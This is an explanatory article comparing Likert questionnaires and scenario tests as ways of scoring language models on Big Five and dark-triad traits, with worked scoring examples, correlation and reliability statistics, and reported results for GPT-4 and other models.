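# Do scenario tests and Likert questionnaires give language models the same trait scores?

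## How questionnaires and scenario tests each produce a trait score

Personality traits are stable tendencies in how someone behaves across many situations. Psychologists have measured them in people for decades, and since about 2022 researchers have given similar tests to large language models, mostly using one of two methods. In a Likert questionnaire, the model rates statements about itself on a graded scale, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a scenario test, the model reads about a situation and picks or recommends an action, and the researcher scores the action by how much of the trait it shows.

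Each method produces one score per trait, and researchers call both kinds of score the model's personality. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, describes a growing literature in which researchers treat questionnaire scores as estimates of a model's underlying traits. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, use the word "personality" for scores from a scenario test. Someone who reads that a model is "highly agreeable" will often have seen only one of the two scores. If the methods disagree, the phrase might describe either how the model answers a questionnaire or how it advises people, and anyone choosing a model to give advice needs to know which.

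### The traits and their questionnaires

Most of this work uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. John and Srivastava (1999), in *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace these traits back to 1936, when the psychologists Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 words for describing people from an unabridged English dictionary. Cattell later cut the list to 35 variables. In 1961 Tupes and Christal reanalysed ratings of people from eight samples and repeatedly found the same five groups of descriptions whose ratings rose and fell together.

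The traits are called "big" because each is very broad. Extraverted people are sociable, assertive and energetic. Agreeable people are trusting, cooperative and sympathetic, and conscientious people are organised, thorough and dependable. Neuroticism covers anxiety, moodiness and being easily upset, and openness covers curiosity, imagination and a taste for art. The five traits summarise how people describe people and did not come from a theory of the mind. Contreras therefore raises the possibility that they miss the ways language models differ from one another.

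The Big Five Inventory (BFI) measures these traits with 44 short phrases, eight to ten per trait, that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...".

The dark triad is a group of three socially aversive traits that psychologists named in 2002. Machiavellianism is cynical, calculating manipulation. Narcissism, in the everyday rather than the clinical sense, is grandiosity and entitlement. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness. All three involve a willingness to use other people, but a Machiavellian person plans ahead and protects their reputation, while a psychopathic person acts impulsively. The usual short measure is the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which has 27 statements, nine per trait. *A critical review of the Short Dark Triad (SD3)* describes it as widely cited and commonly used. Some of its statements, such as one about trouble with the law and another about casual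 sex, don't fit a chatbot well.

### From answers to a self-rating

Some statements describe the opposite of the trait. Someone who agrees with "is reserved" is telling the researcher about low extraversion, so the answer has to count the other way round. On a five-point scale the researcher subtracts it from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1, a 4 into a 2, and leaves a 3 alone. Psychologists call such statements reverse-keyed. Here are the eight extraversion items of the BFI with a set of invented answers:

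| "I see myself as someone who..." | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| is talkative | 4 | 4 |
| is reserved (reverse-keyed) | 4 | 2 |
| is full of energy | 4 | 4 |
| generates a lot of enthusiasm | 5 | 5 |
| tends to be quiet (reverse-keyed) | 2 | 4 |
| has an assertive personality | 3 | 3 |
| is sometimes shy, inhibited (reverse-keyed) | 2 | 4 |
| is outgoing, sociable | 4 | 4 |

The right-hand column adds up to 30, or an average of 3.75 per item. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page reports the sum and Contreras reports averages, which differ only in scale.

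Reverse keying also guards against a respondent who agrees with everything. A model that answered 4 to all eight statements would score 3.25 here, fairly close to the neutral 3. Without reversal it would score 4 and look like an extravert. This protection varies by questionnaire and trait. The BFI reverses 16 of its 44 items. The SD-3 reverses five of its 27, none of them for Machiavellianism, so a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on that trait.

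People usually answer a questionnaire only once, but a researcher can repeat a question to a language model as often as the budget allows. Repetition is useful because a model's answers are partly random. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and draws from those probabilities, so the same statement can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Contreras gave each of 25 models every BFI statement 30 times, always in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and told the model to reply with only a whole number from 1 to 5. The model's score on a statement was the average of its 30 replies. Contreras then reversed the scores that needed reversing and averaged the statement scores for each trait.

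Seven of the 25 models also provide the probability of each answer, so their expected answers can be calculated without sampling. If a model has a 60% chance of answering 4 and a 40% chance of answering 5, its expected answer is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. Across Contreras's questionnaire items, these expected answers correlated with the 30-run averages at .999 on average, out of a maximum of 1. Thirty runs are therefore enough to estimate a model's average answer to a given prompt.

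A model's self-rating is a score under one particular wording of the prompt, and its answers may differ under another. Lee and colleagues used three templates for their questionnaires. The first offers lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", the second offers numbers from 1 ("Very much like me") to 5, and the third asks for a score from 1 for agreement to 5 for disagreement. In both numbered versions a low number means agreement, the reverse of the BFI's own scale, so the researcher has to flip the answers before scoring.

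### Building a scenario test

Scenario tests also come from human psychology, where they are called situational judgment tests (SJTs). *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an item from a German test that covers one component of each Big Five trait. The item measures self-consciousness, a component of neuroticism, without asking respondents to rate their own self-consciousness. Respondents imagine that two colleagues start laughing and whispering during their presentation, then choose one of four responses: wonder whether they said something funny and check their clothes, lose their train of thought, carry on, or ask the two whether anything was unclear. Either of the first two responses earns one point, and the other two earn none.

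Experts normally write such items by hand, which is slow. The German test has 110 items, 22 for each of its five components. Lee and colleagues used a language model to write 8,000 items for TRAIT (short for "Trait of AI Testbench"), which covers the Big Five and the dark triad. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) counts TRAIT among the most representative tests made for language models, so it remains in use two years after its release.

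Lee and colleagues derived the scenarios from the 71 Likert statements in two source questionnaires, 44 from the BFI and 27 from the SD-3. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 expand these statements into 1,600 more specific descriptions of how a person with the trait might behave, an average of 200 per trait. The single statement "talkative", for instance, blurs talking a lot with being the one who starts conversations.

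For each of the 1,600 descriptions, Lee and colleagues then drew 20 entries at random from ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million everyday events and their likely consequences (two people argue, so one wants to avoid the other). GPT-4 picked the five most relevant entries and wrote a situation and a question around each, which produced the 8,000 scenarios. For every scenario, GPT-4 then wrote four short options, two that a person high in the trait would plausibly choose and two that a person low in it would.

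Lee and colleagues show the whole path for one extraversion item, in shortened wording:

1. The BFI statement is "I'm outgoing and sociable."
2. The description narrows it to a preference for sociable hobbies over quiet, solitary ones.
3. The scenario has a user who walks to clear their head and finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The user asks what to do.
4. The options are to start walking alone, to keep the walks social, to take up a new quiet hobby, or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class.

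Keeping the walks social and inviting the new friend are the high-extraversion options.

The "I" in the scenario is someone asking for help, not the respondent as in the BFI statement. Two of the three TRAIT prompts explicitly ask the model which option it would suggest, and the third simply presents the question and the options. The German item asks what the respondent would do. A TRAIT extraversion score therefore measures how often a model steers other people towards company, and treating that as the model's own extraversion takes a further step. Lee and colleagues take that step explicitly by defining personality as an observable pattern of behaviour, with no claim about an inner mechanism. This seems a reasonable definition for a chatbot, which mostly answers people's questions, but it is not what the BFI statement was about.

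### Scoring TRAIT

Lee and colleagues score the model's answers using the method common in multiple-choice exams for language models. They measure the probability the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. Models can favour a letter regardless of the option it labels, so the researchers run every item twice, with the high-trait options at A and C in one order and at B and D in the other. They average each option's probability over the two orders and take the option with the highest average as the model's choice.

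Some invented figures for the walking example show why the second order matters:

| Option | High options at A and C | High options at B and D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the walks social (high) | 40% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Invite a friend to a class (high) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Walk alone (low) | 35% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Take up a quiet hobby (low) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model would count as having picked the sociable answer if we used only the first order. When we average across the orders, it picks the solitary walk, so the item counts as low.

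A TRAIT score is the percentage of items on which the winning option is a high-trait one, whereas a self-rating such as 3.75 is an average strength of agreement. GPT-4, for example, scored 33.7, 33.5 and 38.6 on extraversion under the three prompt wordings. The average is 35.3, so the model recommended the outgoing course in roughly a third of the extraversion scenarios.

Scoring each item only by its most probable option discards information. An item counts the same whether the low option leads narrowly or by a wide margin. The two high options can also split the probability between them: if they averaged 30% each and the solitary walk 35%, the item would count as low even though the model had put 60% of its probability on sociable advice. Some of these distortions will cancel out over the thousand or so items per trait, but not necessarily all of them.

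The large number of scenarios is useful because a model's answer to one scenario, such as one about sociable hobbies, can be a poor guide to its answer to the next. Lee and colleagues checked how often a model gave the same kind of answer to all five scenarios written from one description. For agreeableness and extraversion, the answers split almost evenly on over half of the descriptions (51.9% and 53.1%), with two or three high-trait choices out of five. Answers were more consistent for narcissism, with all five on the same side for 61.2% of descriptions.

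To check item quality, Lee and colleagues had two people judge whether options from a sample of 200 items showed a high or a low level of the trait. Their judgments matched the intended label 97.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The main text calls these raters psychological professionals, while the appendix describes them as two graduate students with a psychology background. If the same rate held across the whole battery, about 200 of the 8,000 items would have a doubtful label. That is a good result for machine-written items, but it supports only the claim that readers can tell the high options from the low ones. It doesn't establish whether choosing those options reflects the same trait that the BFI measures.

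### Graded options and free-text advice

TRAIT scores every choice as either high or low. Contreras wrote 60 scenarios, each with four options that show more of the trait in roughly equal steps and are scored 1 to 4, so a mild choice and an extreme one get different scores. Where possible, the options start with the same words and differ only in the part that shows the trait. For example, all four might give the user three bullet points and then add different things. The software shuffles the options on each of 30 runs, and the model's score on an item is its average across those runs. The scenarios measure chatbot habits, such as wordiness and readiness to refuse, rather than the Big Five. The prompt tells the model to select the response it would be most likely to give, so the model is again choosing for itself rather than advising someone else.

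Multiple-choice tests are artificial, since users seldom give a chatbot four prepared answers. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) let the model reply in its own words to a person asking for advice. Each scenario has two opposed actions, one that shows the trait and one that does not, and a second language model judges which one the reply recommends. The researchers collect 20 replies per scenario, and the scenario's score is the percentage that recommend the trait-showing action, so 15 out of 20 gives 75%.

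Using another model to do the matching adds a possible source of error. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared its decisions with their own on 100 randomly chosen examples and found no disagreement, which is reassuring for such a simple task. They also had to instruct the tested models to commit to one course of action, because chatbots tend to hedge on real dilemmas, so their scores describe what a model advises when the user insists on a straight answer.

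### Base models and alignment tuning

Every chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. Alignment tuning then aims to turn it into a helpful and harmless assistant, which probably changes its trait scores too. Lee and colleagues use the term for several techniques together. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, people or other models judge its answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer.

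A base model assigns a probability to "A" even if it can't follow instructions, so scoring by letter probabilities let Lee and colleagues run TRAIT on both base and fine-tuned models. In one case they tested three successive versions of the same model. Llama2-7B is Meta's base model, Tulu2-7B-SFT is that model fine-tuned on example answers, and Tulu2-7B-DPO is the SFT model trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each version differs from the previous one by a single known stage of training, so a change in its scores can be attributed to that stage.

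## What counts as agreement between the two scores

A self-rating and a scenario score come from different tests with different scales, so they are harder to compare than the scores of Llama2-7B and its two fine-tuned versions, which all come from one test. The two scores can agree in one respect and disagree in another. Level agreement means that a model shows a trait to the same degree on both tests. Rank agreement means that both tests put a group of models in the same order. Statement-level agreement means that a single model acts most often on the statements it endorses most strongly.

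### Three formulas

To compare levels, we first have to put the self-rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Subtract 1 from the average answer, divide by 4 and multiply by 100, so that 3.75 becomes 68.75. A scenario score in per cent already runs from 0 to 100. The level difference for one model is then

D = S − L

where S is the scenario score and L the rescaled self-rating. For a group of models, the level difference is the average of D.

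Rank agreement is a correlation across models. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(L − L̄)(S − S̄) / √[Σ(L − L̄)² × Σ(S − S̄)²]

where L̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the models and each sum has one term per model. It runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's formula uses the distances between models as well as their order, so in a small group one unusual model can produce most of the correlation. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

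Four invented models show that level and rank agreement are independent:

| Model | Self-rating | Scenario scores, order reversed | Scenario scores, 30 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72.5 | 50 |
| B | 77.5 | 75 | 47.5 |
| C | 75 | 77.5 | 45 |
| D | 72.5 | 80 | 42.5 |
| Average | 76.25 | 76.25 | 46.25 |

With the reversed scores, the average level difference is zero but both correlations are −1. Both correlations are 1 with the lower scores, although every model scores 30 points below its self-rating. The averages can also be equal when individual models' scores differ. In the reversed column, model A scores 7.5 points lower in the scenarios and model D scores 7.5 points higher, so the two differences cancel out.

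Statement-level agreement uses the same Pearson formula, but the sums now run over statements, and all the scores come from one model. L is the model's rating of a statement, and S is the percentage of high-trait choices in the scenarios that match that statement. Suppose model A rates four statements at 95, 85, 75 and 65, which average 80. If its scenario scores for those statements are 65, 75, 85 and 95, they also average 80, so the trait scores match perfectly even though the statement-level correlation is −1. If the scenario scores are instead 87.5, 77.5, 67.5 and 57.5, the statement-level correlation is 1, but they average 72.5, which is model A's last-place score in the reversed column.

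Pooling statements from several traits can produce a misleadingly high correlation. Suppose a model rates three agreeableness statements at 90, 80 and 70 and three psychopathy statements at 30, 20 and 10, and its scenario scores for the same statements are 70, 80 and 90 for agreeableness and 10, 20 and 30 for psychopathy. The correlation is −1 within each trait but .86 across all six statements, because the model scores higher on agreeableness than on psychopathy in both tests. The two tests do agree about the levels of the two traits, but the .86 doesn't show which agreeableness statements the model acts on.

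### Why a difference in level is hard to interpret

The two scales have no common unit, so the 30-point gap in the last column of the table doesn't show that the models overrate themselves. A self-rating of 75 is an average answer of "agree", while a scenario score of 75 means the model made the high-trait choice in three out of four scenarios. There is no reason why a model that agrees it is outgoing should choose company in 75% of scenarios rather than 55% or 90%.

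The percentage also depends on how attractive each option is. In the TRAIT item about walks, one of the sociable options is to keep the walks social. If GPT-4 had written "invite a different stranger every day" instead, most models would probably have recommended it less often, and their extraversion scores would have dropped even though the models hadn't changed. The two people who checked TRAIT's options judged only whether each was high or low, not how attractive it was.

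The same thing happens with people. Oostrom, de Vries and de Wit (2019), in *Development and validation of a HEXACO situational judgment test*, gave 72 people both a questionnaire and a human-written SJT. HEXACO is a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility and calls its relative of neuroticism "emotionality". Each SJT item has four options, scored 1 to 4. Rescaling the reported averages to 0–100 gives:

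| Trait | Questionnaire | SJT | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 63 | 80 | .50 |
| Emotionality | 46 | 38 | .52 |
| Extraversion | 65 | 62 | .53 |
| Agreeableness | 53 | 41 | .34 |
| Conscientiousness | 64 | 63 | .55 |
| Openness | 53 | 64 | .78 |

These gaps could mean that people are humbler and less agreeable in practice than they claim. They could equally mean that the humble options were easy to choose and the agreeable ones were hard. Openness has by far the highest correlation despite a gap of about ten points, so we can't tell from a gap in level whether the tests measure the same trait.

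Some scenario tests have even stranger units. In *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019) used two methods to score 546 people's answers to a test of dependability, a component of conscientiousness. One method measured how far each person's answers were from those of four experts, with 0 as a perfect match. The other gave credit for answers that were common in the sample. The average was −3.67 with the first method and 1.55 with the second, and neither can be compared directly with a questionnaire average.

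Psychologists usually deal with this by using norms, which express each score relative to a reference population. The Dutch Ministry of Defence, for instance, reports its applicants' questionnaire results on a nine-step scale based on general selection norms. Language models have no obvious reference population. Researchers could standardise each score within the models they happened to test, but this sets the average to zero in both formats, which removes the difference they wanted to measure.

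Comparing levels within one format avoids this problem, so we can still say that one model chose more agreeable options than another on the same items. An extreme gap between formats can also be informative. If a model strongly agreed with every statement but almost never picked the matching option, the options would have to be very lopsided to explain the gap. A gap of ten or twenty points, like those in the human data, shows very little.

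### What limits a correlation

The two scores don't need a common unit to be correlated, and adding 30 points to every scenario score leaves the correlation unchanged. But a low correlation can come from noise, from models that are too similar, or from too few models.

Noise puts a ceiling on any correlation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is consistent, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives Spearman's formula for its effect:

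observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If the questionnaire has a reliability of .90 and the scenario test .40, a perfect true correlation will appear as √(.90 × .40), or .60. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of the true one. Contreras applied this reasoning to human ratings of how models behave. Those ratings had reliabilities of .31 to .62, so their correlations with self-ratings could be no higher than .55 to .78.

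It's easy to overestimate the reliability of language models' scores. Thirty runs remove nearly all the randomness between runs, but the score still depends on which scenarios the writers included, as TRAIT's split results for agreeableness and extraversion suggest. A different set of scenarios might therefore have ranked the models differently, even if each answer was stable.

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* defines reliability as the variance between respondents divided by the total variance, which includes measurement error. Suppose the error in a trait score has a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100/125, or .80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, reliability on the same test is 6.25/31.25, or .20. The four invented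 models above span only 7.5 points, so a little noise could easily reorder them.

Oostrom and colleagues' data appear to include a human example. They measured honesty-humility in two groups with the same four scenarios and ten questionnaire statements. Among the 72 volunteers, the SJT scores had a standard deviation of 0.46, and the two formats correlated at .50. Among the 157 applicants to the Dutch military, the standard deviation was 0.27 and the correlation was .32. The applicants may also have had more reason to look honest, although the researchers told them the test would not affect the outcome.

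Repeating the test can't supply the missing variety. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model is one individual or a population from which each answer draws a new member. When they ran a Big Five questionnaire repeatedly without telling the models to play a persona, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, the usual check on whether statements group into traits, even after they raised the randomness setting. When comparing models, it seems safest to count each one once. Contreras did this in a factor analysis by giving each of a model's 15 runs a weight of 1/15, so 25 models counted as 25 respondents, not 375.

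Even 25 models is a very small sample for estimating a correlation. If the true correlation is zero, 95% of samples will give a value within ±.666 for 9 models and ±.396 for 25, assuming roughly normal scores and independent models. An observed correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval of about −.25 to .87 with 9 models and .13 to .75 with 25. So a small comparison that finds no significant correlation can't rule out a moderately strong one.

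These ranges are too narrow if the models are related. For example, if the 9 models are three versions each of three base models, and versions of the same base model score almost identically, the correlation is effectively based on about three separate points. With three points, a true correlation of zero can give sample values anywhere within ±.997. Dropping one developer's models at a time, as Contreras did, shows whether a result depends on a single developer's models.

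Models from different families may also be related. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models from different developers have learned from similar data, so they aren't independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the labels five models gave to software carried about as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of .591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, and it found no distinguishable difference between models of the same family and others.

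We can't apply those figures directly to trait scores. If all models share a bias towards agreeable answers, it raises every score without changing their order, but clusters of similar models make a correlation less certain than the number of models suggests. Still, the results give us reason to doubt that picking one model per developer makes a sample independent.

### Separating the trait from the format

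A correlation between the formats, even a healthy one, doesn't establish that they measure the intended trait. Both might reflect something broader, such as a general tendency to give pleasant answers. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and looking at all the correlations together. Here is an invented matrix for a group of models, with reliabilities in brackets:

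| | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Conscientiousness, questionnaire | Agreeableness, scenarios | Conscientiousness, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | (.90) | | | |
| Conscientiousness, questionnaire | .70 | (.90) | | |
| Agreeableness, scenarios | .40 | .25 | (.80) | |
| Conscientiousness, scenarios | .20 | .45 | .50 | (.80) |

The correlations for the same trait across formats are .40 and .45. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero, a condition they call convergent validity. These correlations should also exceed those between different traits in different formats, and they do, since those are .20 and .25.

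The matrix fails the harder requirement, that the same trait in two formats should correlate more strongly than two different traits in one format. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at .70 within the questionnaire and .50 within the scenarios. A model's questionnaire score for conscientiousness therefore predicts its questionnaire score for agreeableness better than its scenario score for agreeableness does. Much of the variation comes from the format, perhaps because some models describe themselves more favourably than others on every trait. Readers would not see this in a paper that reported only the same-trait correlations of .40 and .45. Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement, that the traits correlate with one another in the same pattern throughout the matrix, can only be tested with at least three traits.

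They thought failure was typical of research on individual differences. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test.

Researchers have begun to apply these criteria to language models. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) studies models that play human users and reports an average same-trait correlation of .73 across methods. On two further datasets, the averages were .69 and .61, and 75% and 63% of the tests, respectively, passed all three criteria the paper applied. Models playing different users probably vary much more than chatbots with no assigned role, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the formats agree on a chatbot's own traits.

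### How well the formats agree in people

If humans' questionnaire and scenario scores matched perfectly, any mismatch in language models would be suspicious. They don't. Li and colleagues gave 443 people an SJT written by GPT-4 and the matching parts of the NEO-PI-R, an established Big Five questionnaire. Each test had eight items for each of five components, one per Big Five trait, and the researchers neither edited nor selected GPT-4's items. The ceilings and corrected values below follow from the reliabilities they report (Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well a scale's items hang together):

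| Component | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness (neuroticism) | .68 | .73 | .93 |
| Gregariousness (extraversion) | .67 | .86 | .78 |
| Openness to ideas (openness) | .48 | .77 | .62 |
| Self-discipline (conscientiousness) | .44 | .74 | .60 |
| Compliance (agreeableness) | .36 | .57 | .63 |

The observed correlations average .53. Agreement is worst for compliance, roughly the tendency to give way in a conflict. People's scenario scores for compliance correlated slightly more with their questionnaire scores for gregariousness and openness to ideas (.39 each) than with their questionnaire scores for compliance.

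Li and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a fault in the SJT. Respondents describe themselves in the abstract on a questionnaire but choose what to do in a particular context on an SJT, so the two may measure different aspects of one trait. They also mention a theory that SJTs measure knowledge of when a trait is useful. On that view, compliant people tend to know when giving way works, but someone can know this without being compliant.

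Measurement noise is a simpler explanation for much of the result. Both compliance scales had low reliability (.57 and .58), so even a perfect relationship between them would have produced a correlation of only about .57. After correction for unreliability, the correlation for compliance is level with those for openness to ideas and self-discipline. It also becomes larger than the two rival correlations, which rise to about .55 and .56. Corrections this large are imprecise, but they suggest that compliance isn't a special case.

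Some evidence suggests that the SJT captures part of the trait. In a subsample of 130 students, self-rated psychopathy correlated at −.31 with compliance in the scenarios and −.34 with compliance on the questionnaire. The correlations with self-rated aggression were much less similar, at −.16 for the scenarios and −.50 for the questionnaire, though the questionnaire has the advantage of sharing its format with the aggression scale.

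The full matrix supports the test less strongly than the average of .53 suggests. Li and colleagues single out compliance, but openness to ideas and self-discipline also correlate less strongly across formats than some pairs of different components do. Ignoring signs, only the correlations for self-consciousness and gregariousness exceed every competing correlation, and the margin for gregariousness is small (.67 against .66). Within the NEO-PI-R, different components correlate at .50 on average, almost as high as the average for the same component across formats.

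Scenario tests written by people agree with questionnaires about as well as those written by GPT-4. *Situational Judgment Tests as an Alternative Measure for Personality Assessment* (Mussel, Gatzka and Hewig, 2018) describes the German test that Li and colleagues used as their model. Olaru and colleagues report that its correlations with the NEO-PI-R ran from .41 to .70, and compliance was again the lowest, so GPT-4's writing is unlikely to have caused the low correlation for compliance.

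Scores on Oostrom and colleagues' HEXACO test correlated with questionnaire scores at .34 to .78 in the first sample and .30 to .64 among 110 employees of an accountancy firm. While developing the test, the team had kept the items that correlated best with the intended questionnaire trait and replaced the rest, so some of this agreement comes from how they chose the items. Among the military applicants, the correlations ranged from .10 to .53. They were lowest for emotionality and agreeableness, partly because the military's questionnaire used the Big Five versions of those traits, which are defined differently from the HEXACO versions.

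In Olaru and colleagues' study, the dependability situational judgment test (SJT) correlated at .46 with a dependability questionnaire when they scored it against the experts. When they scored the same answers by how common they were, the correlation was .19. The expert-scored version correlated at .57 with the questionnaire in a second sample of salespeople. In both samples, SJT answers depended more on something specific to the SJT than on the dependability it shared with the other measures.

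Correlations can be much lower. In *Assessing distinguishable social skills in medical admission*, two SJTs for assertive and cooperative social skills correlated at only .10 and .15 with the corresponding questionnaire scales among 575 people. Two questionnaires for the same trait don't always agree well either. *How Similar Are Personality Scales of the "Same" Construct?* (Pace and Brannick, 2010) combined earlier studies and found that scales with the same trait name were often only moderately correlated.

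A correlation of around .5 between the formats in language models would be ordinary by human standards, and even .3 would have precedents. Contreras found an average of −.067 between Likert and scenario items across 25 models, well below both. The human figures are only a rough benchmark, though, because the German, HEXACO and dependability tests all ask what the respondent would do, whereas TRAIT mostly asks what someone else should do. People's advice might follow their self-descriptions less closely than their own choices do.

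## Trait levels on the Big Five and the dark triad

Unlike correlations, trait levels can be compared across tests with just one model. The most detailed comparison is in an appendix to the TRAIT paper, where Lee and colleagues scored six models on TRAIT, its two source questionnaires and Anthropic-Eval. Anthropic-Eval has 8,000 statements that a language model wrote, and the respondent answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. As in a questionnaire, the model describes itself, but there is no graded scale.

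Lee and colleagues averaged the scores over three prompt wordings and rescaled them from 0 to 100. They conclude that the self-assessment scores don't match each other or the TRAIT scores. Their numbers support this, but the mismatch is much larger for some traits and models than for others.

### GPT-4

The strongest of the six models was GPT-4, in its April 2024 version:

| Trait | TRAIT | BFI or SD-3 | Anthropic-Eval |
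|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 92.6 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
| Agreeableness | 85.5 | 82.4 | 96.2 |
| Openness | 58.4 | 73.3 | 80.9 |
| Extraversion | 35.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| Neuroticism | 24.4 | 30.2 | 22.2 |
| Machiavellianism | 11.0 | 21.3 | 13.0 |
| Narcissism | 7.5 | 54.6 | 5.8 |
| Psychopathy | 0.3 | 8.3 | 3.4 |

Lee and colleagues label all the questionnaire scores "BFI", but the BFI has no dark triad statements, so the scores for those three traits must come from the SD-3.

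Developers want chatbots to be helpful and harmless, so we might expect them to score high on agreeableness and conscientiousness and low on the dark traits in any format. The formats would disagree mainly on extraversion and openness, where neither end of the scale is obviously better. GPT-4 roughly fits this guess. Its agreeableness scores are 3 points apart and its psychopathy scores 8, compared with 15 for openness and 19 for extraversion. Conscientiousness is high in both formats, but its scores are 20 points apart.

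TRAIT and the SD-3 disagree on GPT-4's narcissism. GPT-4 almost never recommended the narcissistic option in TRAIT, but its SD-3 score is slightly above the midpoint. The scoring key may be part of the reason, because three of the nine narcissism statements are reverse-keyed, including one about hating to be the centre of attention and one about feeling embarrassed by compliments. A chatbot that strongly disagrees with all nine statements therefore scores 33, not 0. GPT-4's score of 54.6 is still well above that, and corresponds to an average answer of about 3.2 after reversal, close to neutral. On Anthropic-Eval, which also asks the model about itself, GPT-4 scored only 5.8. Asking GPT-4 about itself therefore doesn't always produce a high score, and the SD-3 result seems to come from that test's particular statements or its graded scale.

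The match on psychopathy is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. On TRAIT, GPT-4 scored 0.3, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 0.0 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 1.7, so GPT-4's self-rating of 8.3 is about as close to the other models' scores as to GPT-4's own. A model that avoids endorsing or recommending cruelty will score near the bottom of both tests, as all the leading chatbots of the time did on the scenario test. Low scores on both show that both formats register this avoidance, but not whether they would agree about a model with a moderate level of the trait.

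Some of the scenarios help explain the gap on extraversion. Lee and colleagues print five that GPT-4 wrote from a single description of how over-enthusiasm can overshadow more cautious approaches. In one, the user has an invitation to an exclusive show and a crucial project deadline the next day. Both high-extraversion options are to go, but GPT-4 recommended staying home to work. It chose a low-extraversion option in four of the five scenarios. This is sensible advice about deadlines and office politics, and a very outgoing adviser might well give it too. The description is unusually cautionary, so other extraversion items may be less lopsided.

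By contrast, the agreeableness scenarios that Lee and colleagues print favor the agreeable options. The disagreeable options are often curt, such as telling the user that a companion's comfort isn't their responsibility. GPT-4 chose a considerate option in four out of five scenarios. The way the options are written may therefore explain part of the gap between its agreeableness and extraversion scores.

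### The other five models

The other models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, two chatbots from Meta (Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct), and two models from Mistral (a base model and its tuned version). The averages below include GPT-4. The last column averages the size of each model's gap between TRAIT and the source questionnaire, ignoring direction.

| Trait | TRAIT | BFI or SD-3 | Anthropic-Eval | Average gap, TRAIT and questionnaire |
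|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 63 | 68 | 80 | 9 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 84 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 29 | 46 | 49 | 17 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 58 | 57 | 18 |
| Conscientiousness | 88 | 61 | 72 | 27 |
| Machiavellianism | 19 | 50 | 27 | 31 |
| Psychopathy | 10 | 42 | 22 | 32 |
| Narcissism | 14 | 56 | 29 | 41 |

The guess that roughly fitted GPT-4 doesn't fit the models as a group. The gap between the two formats is smallest for openness and largest for the three dark traits. GPT-3.5 scored 10 for psychopathy and 21 for Machiavellianism in the scenarios, but 51 and 66 on the SD-3. Only Llama-3-8B-Instruct came close to GPT-4's pattern of low scores in both formats. Its two Machiavellianism scores were nearly identical (17.7 and 17.6), but its psychopathy scores differed by 16 points.

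All six models scored higher in the scenarios than in their self-ratings for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and lower for extraversion, neuroticism, psychopathy and narcissism. Most of the self-ratings are near the middle of the scale, so the gaps are largest where the scenario scores are extreme. GPT-3.5's eight self-ratings, for example, all fall between 47 and 68, while its scenario scores run from 10 to 93. The gaps therefore don't necessarily mean that the models behave better than they describe themselves.

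This also explains why the two tests seem to agree on openness. TRAIT's average for openness is 63, which is fairly close to the middle, so a questionnaire that put every model near the middle on every trait would appear to agree with it. The gap of 9 points is therefore poor evidence that the BFI and TRAIT measure the same openness. The scores of individual models are another reason for doubt, since Mistral's tuned model and Llama-2-7B-chat both scored 70 for openness on the BFI but 50 and 76 on TRAIT.

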